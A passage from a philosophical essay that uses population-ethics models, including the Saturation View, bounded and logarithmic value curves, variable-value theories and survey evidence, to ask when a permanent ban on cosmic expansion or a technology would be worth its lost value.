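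The result can be very different if experiences are the units. Bostrom's 10^16 lives contain roughly 10^25 seconds of experience. If each second counts as one experience, there are ten for every form. That could be enough to get near the ceiling, but only if a few instances of each form bring it close to its maximum. Suppose that h instances bring a form halfway there. N experiences spread evenly over M forms then achieve

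N / (N + hM)

of the highest possible value. This is the bounded formula R/(R + k), with a half-value scale of hM. The table assumes that the unrestrained civilization has ten billion people around each of 10^22 stars for a billion years, which puts it very close to the ceiling in every row.

| Instances that bring a form halfway to its maximum | s, counting lives | s, counting seconds |
|---|---|---|
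| 1 | 10^−8 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10^−9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10^−11 | 0.01 |

A civilization confined to Earth might keep nine-tenths of the attainable value or a hundred-millionth of it, depending on the unit. Forethought leans towards experiences as the unit. If lives were the units, helping someone with a very unusual life could be better than giving a larger benefit to a worse-off person whose life resembled many others.

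Counting experiences may also reduce the number of forms, because a modest number of experiences can combine into a vast number of different lives, much as a few dozen letters can make up every book. The 0.91 in the table is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that people spread their time evenly over all 10^24 forms. Most seconds of most lives are ordinary, and a billion people washing dishes would add very little variety.

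The main obstacle for a defender of restraint is the number of instances. MacAskill wants value to stay almost linear until the number of near-copies is very large, a feature he calls soft saturation. He supposes, for illustration, that a form might need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas, or about 10^36, to get more than halfway to its maximum value. The unrestrained civilization in the table would have only about 10^24 instances of each form. For both civilizations, value would then be almost proportional to the number of experiences, and s would be about 10^−23, the ratio of a billion people to 10^32. A believer in the Saturation View could therefore reject a permanent ban as firmly as a total utilitarian.

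How similar two experiences must be to count as the same form matters as much as the number of copies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Saturation View* suggests that the number of morally distinct experiences may grow like 2 to the power of the number of neurons, far more than anyone will ever have. No form would then come near its maximum value, and total value would again be linear in resources. MacAskill rejects such fine distinctions. He treats two experiences that differ only in the shade of a background object almost exactly like copies.

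### New kinds of mind

A civilization may not need much matter to achieve great variety. Bostrom estimates that a computer powered by one star could run 10^25 human minds at once. That is ten for each of the 10^24 forms, so a civilization that never left the solar system could realize every form, even if lives were the units. A ban on interstellar travel would then sacrifice little value if a few instances of each form were enough. A ban on digital minds would leave the same civilization with only biological lives, and its retained share would stay tiny.

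The kinds of mind matter as well as their number. MacAskill argues that a future full of joyful and very diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human in origin and inspiration, with no AI or alien-like forms. Human experiences may be only a small part of the range of possible experiences. If that part held 1% of the total possible value, a civilization limited to human-like minds could never have a retained share above 0.01, even if it settled every star it could reach. The break-even risk for a ban on new kinds of mind would therefore be at least 99%.

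The 1% is hypothetical and cannot be measured. MacAskill treats distances between types and the sizes of regions mainly as mathematical tools for expressing moral judgements. Someone who thinks that love, friendship and understanding make up most of what is worth having, and that humans can experience them about as well as any other mind could, may give the human region most of the landscape. A ban on new minds would then sacrifice little of value. Cosmos Institute regards this freedom as a flaw, because a theorist who draws the map and chooses the measurements will get whatever results they want.

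Expansion also would not automatically produce variety. As MacAskill points out, many future beings trying to make their own lives as good as possible might all settle on the same best life. He suggests that different groups would need to agree to live very differently. A restrained civilization could make the same agreement, and might find it easier to keep than one scattered across millions of light years.

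### Dependence on distant beings

On the Saturation View, the value of a life can depend on whether similar beings exist in unreachable galaxies, so the theory violates separability. With the toy function, the first unit of intensity at a point adds 0.5, while the tenth adds only 0.009. If aliens had already supplied the first nine units, a human experience of the same kind would be worth about 1/55 as much as in an empty universe.

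MacAskill considers this dependence mild. Each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, so the values of two populations with entirely different experiences add together. Aliens whose experiences are nothing like ours therefore make no difference to how we should rank our own options. If a trillion perfect replicas of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

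The wager over a ban is more sensitive than these examples suggest, because it compares human-like lives with a much wider range of possible lives. Suppose the landscape has ten equally valuable regions. A restrained civilization fills one with human-like experiences, while an unrestrained civilization fills all ten.

| What aliens have already filled | Value after extinction | Value with a ban | Value with expansion | s | p* |
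|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The nine other regions | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| The human region | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If aliens have already produced every kind of value except the human kind, a ban preserves the only thing humanity could add, so no risk is worth taking. If aliens are much like us, a civilization that restrains itself adds nothing, so any chance of expansion is better. We have no idea which case is closer to the truth.

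In a comment on MacAskill's post, Tobias Häberli makes the related complaint that the value of our actions would depend on facts about distant aliens that we can probably never learn. He adds that the theory's sensible results in ordinary situations are a weak defence, because the repugnant conclusion, which the theory was meant to avoid, also arises only with enormous populations. Tarsney himself, with colleagues, has made a similar objection to summing the average welfare of each generation. They argued that the ancient Egyptians no longer matter on that approach, but other intuitively irrelevant lives still do.

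The problem is harder if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many experiences of every type, because each type then already contributes as much value as it can and nothing humanity does can add more. Forethought concedes that this may well be our situation. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience still makes an infinitesimal improvement. With the toy function, adding n units to an infinite intensity H raises the level by about n/H². This improvement is proportional to n, so the retained share of a civilization on Earth would fall back to roughly its linear value.

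### Cheap suffering

MacAskill regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, adding more of a common kind makes the world almost no worse. If six cells in the toy model each contain a million units of negative intensity, adding more of the same suffering, even a trillion times as much, could lower the world's value by at most 0.000006. One barely good life with a welfare of 0.001 in an empty central cell would add about 0.001. In this model, creating that life together with all the extra suffering would therefore be an improvement. Yet, as Häberli says, torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered something similar.

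The obvious fix is to let the disvalue of suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness levels off. But then preventing a tiny chance of a sufficiently large amount of suffering would outweigh any good future, which is again fanatical. MacAskill argues that every theory that maximizes expected value and sets a lower limit on value has a version of the problem this fix is meant to solve. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain immense suffering. Such a theory can favour a policy that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second.

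He would soften the problem by setting the lower limit astronomically far down and keeping disvalue almost linear until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. Additional suffering would then count for little only in very strange worlds, but some of the futures in this wager are that strange. A civilization that fills 10^22 star systems could repeat the same miseries so many times that further repetitions would add almost no disvalue under the theory, whereas a civilization on one planet could not.

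### Why the ceiling should be finite

Like any finite ceiling, this one lets the theory refuse gambles with very poor odds. Forethought considers a guaranteed good outcome B and a gamble that offers a better outcome with probability p and nothing otherwise. The guarantee is better whenever

p < V(B) / Vmax

where Vmax is the ceiling. Here p is the chance of success, whereas p* is a probability of catastrophe. A chance of success below V(B)/Vmax is the same as a risk of catastrophe above 1 − V(B)/Vmax. If the best feasible future comes very close to the ceiling, V(B)/Vmax equals s and the condition becomes the familiar p* = 1 − s.

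MacAskill's condition is stricter than it needs to be if the best feasible future falls well short of the ceiling. Suppose the restrained future reaches 30% of the ceiling and the best feasible future reaches 60%. The condition for refusing the gamble is then a risk above 70%. But the restrained future is worth half as much as the best feasible one (s = 0.5), so the ban is better at any risk above 50%.

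The ceiling also blocks an argument that leads to fanaticism through a series of small trades. Each trade multiplies total welfare by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. Each looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the chance of success is only about 2 in 10^22. The Saturation View provides a natural place to stop, because at some point the only way to create ten times as much welfare is to add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance.

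A reader of Forethought's summary asked why the curve should have a ceiling, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. One reason, from the draft's discussion of fanaticism, is that a logarithm has no upper limit and so would not prevent fanaticism. A logarithm would also bring back the repugnant conclusion, though it would take far more barely good lives to outweigh an excellent world.

Some philosophers would accept a limited form of fanaticism. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends one for cases of rescue and argues that it is compatible with some kinds of risk aversion and some ways of discounting small probabilities. MacAskill, by contrast, is more willing to put a limit on value itself, because he finds it unsatisfying to avoid fanaticism by changing decision theory.

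For the wager, the shape of the curve below the ceiling matters more than whether a ceiling exists. With ten seconds of experience for each form on Earth and about 10^24 in the expanding civilization, the toy function gives s = 0.91 and a break-even risk of 9%. A logarithm gives

s = log(1 + 10) / log(1 + 10^24) ≈ 0.04

and a break-even risk of 96%. A curve that followed the logarithm up to 10^24 instances and levelled off soon afterwards would have a finite ceiling, so it would avoid fanaticism. It would still put the break-even risk at about 96%.

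## How steep the diminishing returns must be, and where the ceiling must lie

A ban can be a large loss even with diminishing returns, because a restrained civilization would have far fewer resources than an unrestrained one. If the Sun's total output is 1 unit, the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 10^−9 units, and the 10^22 stars of the affectable universe supply about 10^22 units. A civilization that stays on Earth therefore has only about 10^−31 of the resources it could have reached. The table shows the retained share s and the break-even risk p* for civilizations confined to Earth and to the solar system.

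| Value of resources R | Earth: s | Earth: p* | Solar system: s | Solar system: p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √R | 3 × 10^−16 | practically 100% | 10^−11 | practically 100% |
| log(1 + R/k), k = 10^−9 | 1% | 99% | 29% | 71% |
| R/(R + k), k = 10^−9 | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% | 0.0000001% |
| R/(R + k), k = 1 | 10^−9 | 99.9999999% | 50% | 50% |
| R/(R + k), k = 1 million | 10^−15 | practically 100% | 10^−6 | 99.9999% |

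The logarithmic figures for the solar system come from this calculation, in base 10:

V(solar system) = log(1 + 1/10^−9) = log(1 + 10^9) ≈ 9

V(affectable universe) = log(1 + 10^22/10^−9) = log(1 + 10^31) ≈ 31

s = 9/31 ≈ 0.29, so p* ≈ 0.71

Even if value grows only as the square root of resources, R, the solar system alone provides just a hundred-billionth of the attainable value, because the attainable resources are 22 powers of ten greater than the solar system's. For it to provide half, value would have to grow as R^a with an exponent of about 0.014. A thousand star systems would then be only 10% better than one.

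With a logarithm, small civilizations have a much larger retained share, because every tenfold increase in resources eventually adds the same amount of value. The size of that share depends on k, which marks where the curve starts to bend. If k is as low as it plausibly could be, at roughly the 100 watts that keep one human body alive, the solar system's retained share is 53% and Earth's is 33%. Even in this extreme case, a ban on leaving the solar system is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 47%.

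Only the bounded curve can make a ban the better choice at ordinary levels of risk, and only if k, the amount of resources at which value reaches half its ceiling, is small enough. If a ban leaves resources R and the alternative gets close to the ceiling, the ban is better when the risk exceeds p*, which is about k/(R + k). At a 15% risk, k must therefore be below 18% of R, and at a 5% risk, below about 5% of R. For a ban to be better for a civilization on Earth facing a 15% risk, value would have to reach half its ceiling at no more than about 3,000 times humanity's present energy use.

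If returns level off faster, as on an exponential curve, k can be somewhat larger, up to 37% of R at a 15% risk and 23% at a 5% risk. But on either curve, a ban sacrifices little value only if a civilization can nearly reach the ceiling with the resources the ban leaves.

The same ceiling can therefore support one ban and count against another. If k is 10^−4, a civilization that uses the whole solar system gets 99.99% of the attainable value, while one that stays on Earth gets 0.001%. Someone with this view should accept a ban on interstellar travel even if it prevents only a very small risk, and reject a ban on leaving Earth even if it prevents a very large one.

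### Concave views without a ceiling

MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside views that are concave but unbounded. They argue that these views violate separability, as views with a ceiling do, and lead to fanaticism, as linear views do. They also call these views "fussier" than bounded ones, meaning that fewer possible futures come close to the best.

The objection from separability is sound. A square-root curve lets distant, unaffected lives influence choices under risk, as the example of the lost colonists showed. Among curves that apply diminishing returns to total value, only the exponential avoids this, and it has a ceiling.

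The charge of fanaticism is justified against the square root but less so against the logarithm. The earlier choice was between a guaranteed good society in the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of filling the affectable universe and extinction otherwise. Under the square root, the gamble is worth a million times as much as the society. Under the logarithm in the table, the society is worth 9 and the gamble 0.0003. Even with a 0.1% chance of success, the gamble would match the society only if the prize contained about 10^8,991 star systems.

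The logarithm is still fanatical in principle. As with the Saturation View, a ceiling just above the value of the best feasible future would remove the fanaticism and leave s almost unchanged. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for dismissing unbounded views would not apply to this capped logarithm, but it would still rule out a ban at any risk below about 71%.

The claim that the logarithmic view is fussier than a bounded view is true only if the bounded view has a low ceiling. On the logarithmic curve, about 3 million star systems, a tiny part of the Milky Way, are enough for half the value of the best feasible future. A bounded curve with a low ceiling would require fewer, but one with a half-value scale of a billion star systems would require far more.

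MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how a total utilitarian might face diminishing returns in practice. A civilization might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, and would try the most promising methods first. It might also trade with civilizations it can never contact, with each side acting on its predictions of the other, or with beings running our world as a simulation. In both cases it would start with the most valuable partners.

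These possibilities are too speculative to support a ban. The most promising methods might need little energy but require exactly the technology that a ban would forbid. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that, under some ways of representing infinite value, more resources would still produce proportionally more of it.

### Population theories with diminishing returns

Variable-value theories of population offer a more direct reason for value to level off. Thomas Hurka introduced them in 1983 in response to the repugnant conclusion, and Yew-Kwang Ng examined a similar theory in 1989. Tarsney and Thomas write the simplest version as

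V = average wellbeing × g(N)

where N is the number of people who ever live and g rises ever more slowly towards an upper limit. In small populations g can be almost a straight line, so value is close to total wellbeing. In very large ones g barely changes, so only the average matters.

The theory does not determine how big a population must be to count as large. Tarsney and Thomas point out that g can stay as close as we like to a straight line up to any population size. Variable-value theories are therefore compatible with every half-value scale in the table, and a defender of restraint needs some other reason to choose a low one.

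Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, tested how fast the value of extra lives can fall by adapting the economist Matthew Rabin's argument about expected utility and risk. Rabin showed that someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount at all. A utility curve that bends noticeably over each small range must bend enormously over a large one. Similarly, judgements about adding one person to the world can limit how much a theory discounts the value of adding billions.

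They start from the premise that adding a very well-off person, without harming anyone, should not make the world worse. Their example is a professor in a rich country today, whom they place at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime wellbeing. Because they expect people in the future to be much better off, adding the professor would lower average wellbeing over the whole of history, and the increase in g(N) must make up for that.

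Suppose that g(N) = N^α and that average wellbeing is γ times the professor's. One more professor lowers the average by a fraction of about (1 − 1/γ)/N and raises N^α by a fraction of about α/N, so the addition does no harm only if α is at least 1 − 1/γ. This minimum is 0.67 when γ is 3 and 0.80 when γ is 5.

Spears and Stefánsson point out that with α at 0.67, about 32 million people with a wellbeing of 0.1 are better than 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 100, which opponents of the repugnant conclusion would dislike. If population grows in proportion to resources and everyone is equally well off, the solar system's retained share under a ban is about 2 × 10^−15 for α = 0.67 and 3 × 10^−18 for α = 0.80. Both are well below the 10^−11 given by the square root.

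A power of N has no upper limit, so that version is not a test of ceilings. The curve N/(N + k) does have one. Let the professor's wellbeing be 1. A civilization of N people with average wellbeing γ is then worth γN/(N + k), and adding the professor changes this to

(γN + 1) / (N + k + 1)

Adding a professor always moves a civilization's value to somewhere between its old value and 1, the limit of what any number of professors could be worth. It therefore lowers the value of any civilization already worth more than 1.

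This limits the retained share. If adding the professor must not make a restrained civilization worse, that civilization can be worth at most 1. Suppose the best feasible future gets close to the ceiling and its people are three times as well off as the professor. It is then worth about 3, so s is at most a third and p* is at least 67%. A ban would be better at a 15% risk only if people in the best feasible future were less than 18% better off than a professor is today.

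The condition is even more damaging if it must also hold in the best feasible future. If γ is 3, the half-value scale would have to be at least twice the population of the settled universe. Value would then be nearly proportional to population, and s for the solar system would fall to about 10^−22.

Spears and Stefánsson also examine rank-discounted theories, which rank people from worst off to best off and multiply each person's weight by a constant β for every step up the ranking. Adding a professor moves everyone who is better off than the professor up one step, which reduces their weight. Spears and Stefánsson estimate that 182 million people alive today are better off than the professor. If those people are only slightly better off, β must exceed 0.99999995. If they are about six times as well off, β must be about 0.999999999.

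These figures count only people alive today, and Spears and Stefánsson note that including future generations would push β closer to 1. Without future generations, the figures favour restraint, because a population of equally well-off people would reach half the ceiling at about 14 million people with the lower β and 700 million with the higher, so ten billion people would be practically at the ceiling. But if 10^16 people will live under a ban, each twice as well off as the professor, the half-value scale must be at least 10^16 people, and the restrained civilization can be at most halfway to the ceiling.

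Spears and Stefánsson conclude that calibrated variable-value theories largely agree with total utilitarianism about policies that affect relatively few people. A permanent ban affects nearly everyone who might ever live, so the two views could still disagree about it. A defender of restraint can also reject the condition about the professor and hold that, in a large civilization of people much happier than us, one more life like the professor's makes things slightly worse. This is an uncomfortable view of a good life that harms nobody, but someone could reasonably accept it if they find it less objectionable than preferring near-certain extinction to a good society.

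### What surveys show about larger populations

Surveys provide some direct evidence of how people value extra lives. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment, which analysed answers from 789 Americans who compared civilizations of different sizes. Each civilization would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets available and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. One group compared happy civilizations and the other unhappy ones, and then both groups compared civilizations whose people had neutral lives. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilization) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

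| Lives of the inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The happy row looks like strong evidence for a low ceiling. The larger civilization always has ten times as many people, so someone who valued populations logarithmically would have about the same preference in every column. Instead, the preference for more people weakened and then reversed across the columns. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, the median answer was 1.5 million people.

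But a ceiling on the value of happy lives cannot explain the reversal. As a civilization approached such a ceiling, extra people would add less and less, and the ratings should have fallen towards 4 without going below it. Ratings for neutral lives also fell, by 1.17 points compared with 1.41 for happy lives, even though neutral lives contain no net happiness for a ceiling to limit. Most of the decline therefore seems to reflect a dislike of very large populations in general. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled out overpopulation.

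Subtracting the neutral ratings gives a rough measure of how much happiness or unhappiness itself mattered. From the smallest comparison to the largest, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 points to 0.23, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 to 1.16. This could mean that the value of both happiness and suffering levels off, or that people respond weakly to large numbers of any kind. We cannot tell which from ratings on a seven-point scale, because they measure the strength of a preference, not the amount of value.

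Another experiment by Caviola and colleagues suggests insensitivity. Its 369 participants rated the effect of adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person to a world that was either empty or already contained ten billion people with neutral lives. On a scale where 4 meant no change, adding the happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the full one, while adding the unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14. Both effects were roughly half as large in the full world, but few people would say on reflection that one person's extreme misery is only half as bad because ten billion other people exist. Participants may have been judging the change in average happiness, which one person can determine in an empty world but barely affect in a full one.

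People also neglect numbers in cases where a moral ceiling is implausible. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people offered about the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another of their own experiments, participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40, which gives the same total happiness. Only 35% of those who considered happy populations correctly calculated the total for the first civilization. But participants who calculated correctly still preferred the smaller, happier population, so miscalculation cannot fully explain the preference.

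If insensitivity came only from haste, careful thought should reduce it. Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 would be better than a larger population at a level of 50, telling some to follow their first reaction and others to think hard. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for the larger population.

| Size of the larger population | First reaction | After reflection |
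|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection made people more favourable to the larger population, but hardly more sensitive to its size. Increasing the population from 100,000 to a billion raised the score by 0.20 among those who followed their first reaction and by 0.27 among those who thought harder. Believers in a low ceiling can fairly point out that the pattern survived reflection, but people may still have failed to grasp the difference in scale, because the instruction to think hard did not help anyone imagine a billion lives.

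The median answer of 1.5 million people may describe the best size for one society, not for humanity as a whole. Caviola and colleagues caution that their instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere, and a settled universe could contain any number of societies of that size. If 1.5 million were the best total for humanity, the present population would be thousands of times too large, and a restrained civilization of ten billion would be even worse.

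Answers about size may also reflect a wish for humanity to last. The research poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* describes a study in which people preferred 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years to 1 billion at a time for 300 years, although total numbers and happiness were equal. This could support restraint, because a civilization around one star could last a very long time. But the study does not show how many happy lives people would give up for a longer history. If continuation were the only source of value that a ban preserved in full, and other value grew in proportion to resources, a ban at a 15% risk would be justified only if continuation made up at least 85% of the value of the best feasible future, and everything people could do around the other 10^22 stars were therefore worth less than a fifth as much as humanity's survival.

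## How bad things and imperfect success change the comparison

The formula p* = 1 − s takes the best feasible future for granted once a civilization has gone ahead and avoided catastrophe, but the survivors might leave most galaxies empty, put them to poor use or fill some of them with misery. Let f be the average value of the future if the civilization goes ahead and survives. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)f, and the break-even point becomes

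p* = 1 − s/f

| Retained share (s) | Value after going ahead and surviving (f) | Break-even risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | None: the ban is better at any risk |
| 10^−22 | 0.05 | 1 − 2 × 10^−21 |

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.7, the ban would be better even if the technology were perfectly safe, because the restrained future is worth more than the future that usually follows success. If s is instead 10^−22, a disappointing cosmic future makes no practical difference to the comparison, because a civilization that wastes 95% of its potential still achieves 5 × 10^20 times as much as one around a single star.

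The retained share, s, needs a similar correction because most estimates of it describe the best that a restrained civilization could do. Suppose that ordinary human failings reduce any civilization's value by 30%, whatever its size. A restrained future that could have been worth 0.8 is then worth 0.56, f is 0.7, and p* is still 20%, as it was without failings. Failings change the break-even point only if they reduce one civilization's value by a larger percentage than the other's.

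Whether a bad outcome counts as a catastrophe or a disappointing success is partly a matter of definition. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance that AI takes over and creates nothing of value, and otherwise a future worth 0.9. If the takeover counts as a catastrophe, p = 15% and f = 0.9. If it counts as a worthless form of survival, p = 5% and f = 0.81. Going ahead is worth about 0.77 either way, but taking p from one method and f from the other gives the wrong answer.

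A ban also does most of its good in unpromising worlds. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated and badly run, so its future is probably worth less than average even if it survives. Suppose f is 0.9 and a restrained future is worth 0.8 in worlds where the technology would have been safe, but only 0.5 in worlds where it would have killed everyone. The ban loses 0.1 in the safe worlds and gains 0.5 in the others. It breaks even when 0.5p = 0.1(1 − p), at a risk of 17% instead of 11%.

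### How far a typical future may fall short

MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the essay's arguments about moral agreement and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them further.

One reason for such a low figure is that many things may have to go right together. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on any one of them makes the total value low. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. The ratio of the two gives an f of about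 0.07, which is within MacAskill's range. But the choice of five is arbitrary, and f would be about 0.26 with two factors and 0.02 with ten.

The values of s and f must come from the same moral view, so MacAskill's estimate that f is 0.075 can't be combined with just any value of s. If value has a low ceiling, s might be, say, 0.8. But if bad things don't spoil the result, a civilization that uses the galaxies rather inefficiently still gets close to that ceiling, so f is nearly 1 and p* is about 20%. On the linear view, f may well be 0.075, but s is 10^−22 and p* is practically 1. Neither view supports a ban at every level of risk. Someone reaches that conclusion only by combining s from the low-ceiling view with f from the linear view, and MacAskill does not tie the 0.075 estimate to a low ceiling.

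### Two ways to count bad things under a ceiling

On a linear view, suffering simply subtracts from the total. If 1% of everything is bad in both the small civilization and the large one, each loses the same share of its value and the ratio between them doesn't change. A ceiling complicates matters, because we have to decide whether to subtract the bad things before or after applying the curve. Let g be the quantity of good things, b the quantity of bad things, and φ a curve that levels off:

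Joint counting: V = φ(g − b)

Separate counting: V = φ(g) − φ(b)

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), joint counting gives the mixed future a value of 0.90 and the pure one 0.83. Separate counting gives the mixed future only 0.41, because the first unit of bads subtracts 0.5 however many goods there are. The pure future's value is still 0.83, so the two methods rank the futures in opposite orders.

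The disagreement becomes extreme at cosmic scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view that totals goods and bads separately, treats them symmetrically, and puts common-sense utopia, the excellent society in our solar system, at least halfway to the ceiling on value. They then imagine a civilization that spans all 10^22 stars of the affectable universe and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be a few millionths of a cent. But it amounts to one star system's worth of bads, which is enough to go at least halfway to the limit on disvalue. Even if the goods are practically at their ceiling, the civilization ends up with less than half of the attainable value.

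MacAskill and Moorhouse do not apply this result to a technology ban, but the same toy function makes the calculation easy. Let one unit be what a single star system can produce, and suppose that 1% of a restrained civilization in our solar system is bad:

V = φ(0.99) − φ(0.01) = 0.497 − 0.010 ≈ 0.49

For a cosmic civilization with ten star systems' worth of bads, the goods are so close to their ceiling that

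V = φ(10^22) − φ(10) ≈ 1 − 0.91 = 0.09

The restrained civilization is therefore more than five times as good. The table compares it with cosmic civilizations that contain different quantities of bads.

| Bads in the cosmic civilization | Share of its resources | f | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 51% |
| A tenth of a star system's worth | 10^−23 | 0.91 | 46% |
| One star system's worth | 10^−22 | 0.5 | 2% |
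| Ten star systems' worth | 10^−21 | 0.09 | None: the ban is better at any risk |
| 10^20 star systems' worth | 1% | 10^−20 | None: the ban is better at any risk |

Separate counting thus supports restraint more strongly than any other approach considered so far. Going ahead would be worth any risk only if a cosmic civilization would be almost perfectly free of suffering and injustice, which few people would expect. Forethought is especially worried about threats, in which one group extorts concessions from another by promising to create something the other group abhors, such as mistreated animals. If groups carried out such threats with even a small but meaningful fraction of the future's resources, the whole future would probably have zero or negative value on a symmetric separate view.

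Under joint counting, bad things have the opposite effect on the wager. If 1% of both civilizations is bad, the restrained one is worth φ(0.98), or 0.49, and the cosmic one is worth almost exactly 1, so the break-even risk p* is about 51%. If 40% of both is bad, the restrained civilization is worth only φ(0.2), or 0.17, while the cosmic one still has a net 2 × 10^21 units of goods and is still worth almost exactly 1. The break-even risk rises to 83% because the cosmic civilization is large enough to make up for its failures and the restrained one is not.

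### Objections to separate counting

Separate counting gives small flaws enormous weight. In the example, bads take up 1% of the restrained civilization, while ten star systems' worth of bads take up 10^−21 of the cosmic one. If the bads are miserable lives, a person born at random into the cosmic civilization would be 10^19 times less likely to have one, yet that civilization ranks far lower on this view. A defender can reply that ten star systems full of misery is a horrifying amount, and that no number of happy people elsewhere makes it acceptable. Many people would agree about the horror, which is a reason to care intensely about suffering but not to think that the value of happiness has a low ceiling.

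With a higher ceiling, bad things would reduce a cosmic civilization's value less. If a civilization needed 10^18 star systems to get halfway to each limit, a cosmic civilization could devote a millionth of its resources to bad things and still be worth about 0.99. But the restrained civilization would then have an s of about 10^−18. Counting good and bad things separately helps the case for restraint only if the ceiling is low enough that even a small share of bad things greatly reduces a cosmic civilization's value.

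Limiting disvalue creates problems too. If goods and bads are counted separately, extra suffering adds almost no disvalue once there is already a great deal of it, as on the Saturation View. Joint counting with a lower limit has a similar flaw. Suppose the world contains 99 units of net bads, for a value of −0.99 on a symmetric version of the toy curve. A gamble with an even chance of cancelling all of them or making things unimaginably worse has an expected value of about −0.5, so the view recommends taking it.

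Dropping the lower limit therefore seems natural. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this with the example of a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in agony. A powerful technology would either end civilization painlessly before the agony began or multiply the number of victims by ten. It is at least plausible that ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad, in which case the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. Making a wonderful society ten times as large may make it much less than ten times as good, but the badness of suffering does not seem to level off in the same way.

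Without a lower limit, even less misery is enough to spoil a cosmic future. If goods follow the toy curve and each unit of bads subtracts 1, ten star systems' worth of bads gives f = 1 − 10 = −9, while the restrained civilization is still worth 0.49. Going ahead is then worse than extinction, so a higher risk of extinction makes it less bad, and the formula for p* no longer applies.

### Objections to joint counting

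Joint counting tolerates small flaws, but it has a problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale-tipping. Suppose N units of goods exactly balance one unit of bads. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods is then worth nothing, the same as extinction. If we add one common-sense utopia around one more star, the whole future becomes as good as that utopia alone, which is at least halfway to the best possible future. It is hard to believe that one star could make so much difference among millions of galaxies, particularly when a million of them are full of misery.

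Joint counting can also favour extinction. If good futures have a low ceiling and bad ones have no floor, a cosmic civilization has about one unit of value to gain and 10^22 units to lose. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that human survival would have negative expected value if there were more than about one chance in 10^22 that someone would use all reachable resources to make things as bad as possible. The same arithmetic applies to separate counting without a floor. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one way to avoid this conclusion. If humanity died out, aliens might settle our part of the universe, and they might be even more likely to create something terrible.

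A permanent ban that never fails would confine a civilization to one star, where it could create at most one star system's worth of misery. If its good future is worth 0.5 and its worst is worth −1, its expected value is positive as long as the chance of the worst is below a third. But if there is even a one in 10^22 chance that the civilization will eventually break out and fill the universe with suffering, the expected loss is greater than anything the ban could preserve. No institution could make a ban that reliable. Anyone who defends restraint because it limits misery must also explain why painless extinction wouldn't be better.

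Combining a low ceiling on what our civilization adds to the universe with joint counting and a limit on disvalue avoids the pull towards extinction and still gives the restrained civilization a substantial s. This combination still has the scale-tipping problem, the reckless gambles in very bad worlds and the difficulties of difference-making views. Because it uses joint counting, it also loses the advantage that separate counting gives to small civilizations.

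### Freedom under a permanent ban

The restrained civilization in the examples so far is fairly happy and has few bad things in it. Whether that is realistic depends on what it takes to permanently stop everyone from building a technology. The loss could be much larger than the 5% in the example of a strong world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe if people never escape it, even if nobody dies.

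If the value of a society is a product of factors, one serious flaw can change which option is better. A restrained civilization that scores 0.95 on each of five factors has a value of s = 0.77. With f = 0.9, the ban is better at any risk above 14%. If enforcement reduces freedom from 0.95 to 0.3 and leaves the other factors unchanged, s falls to 0.24 and the break-even risk rises to 73%.

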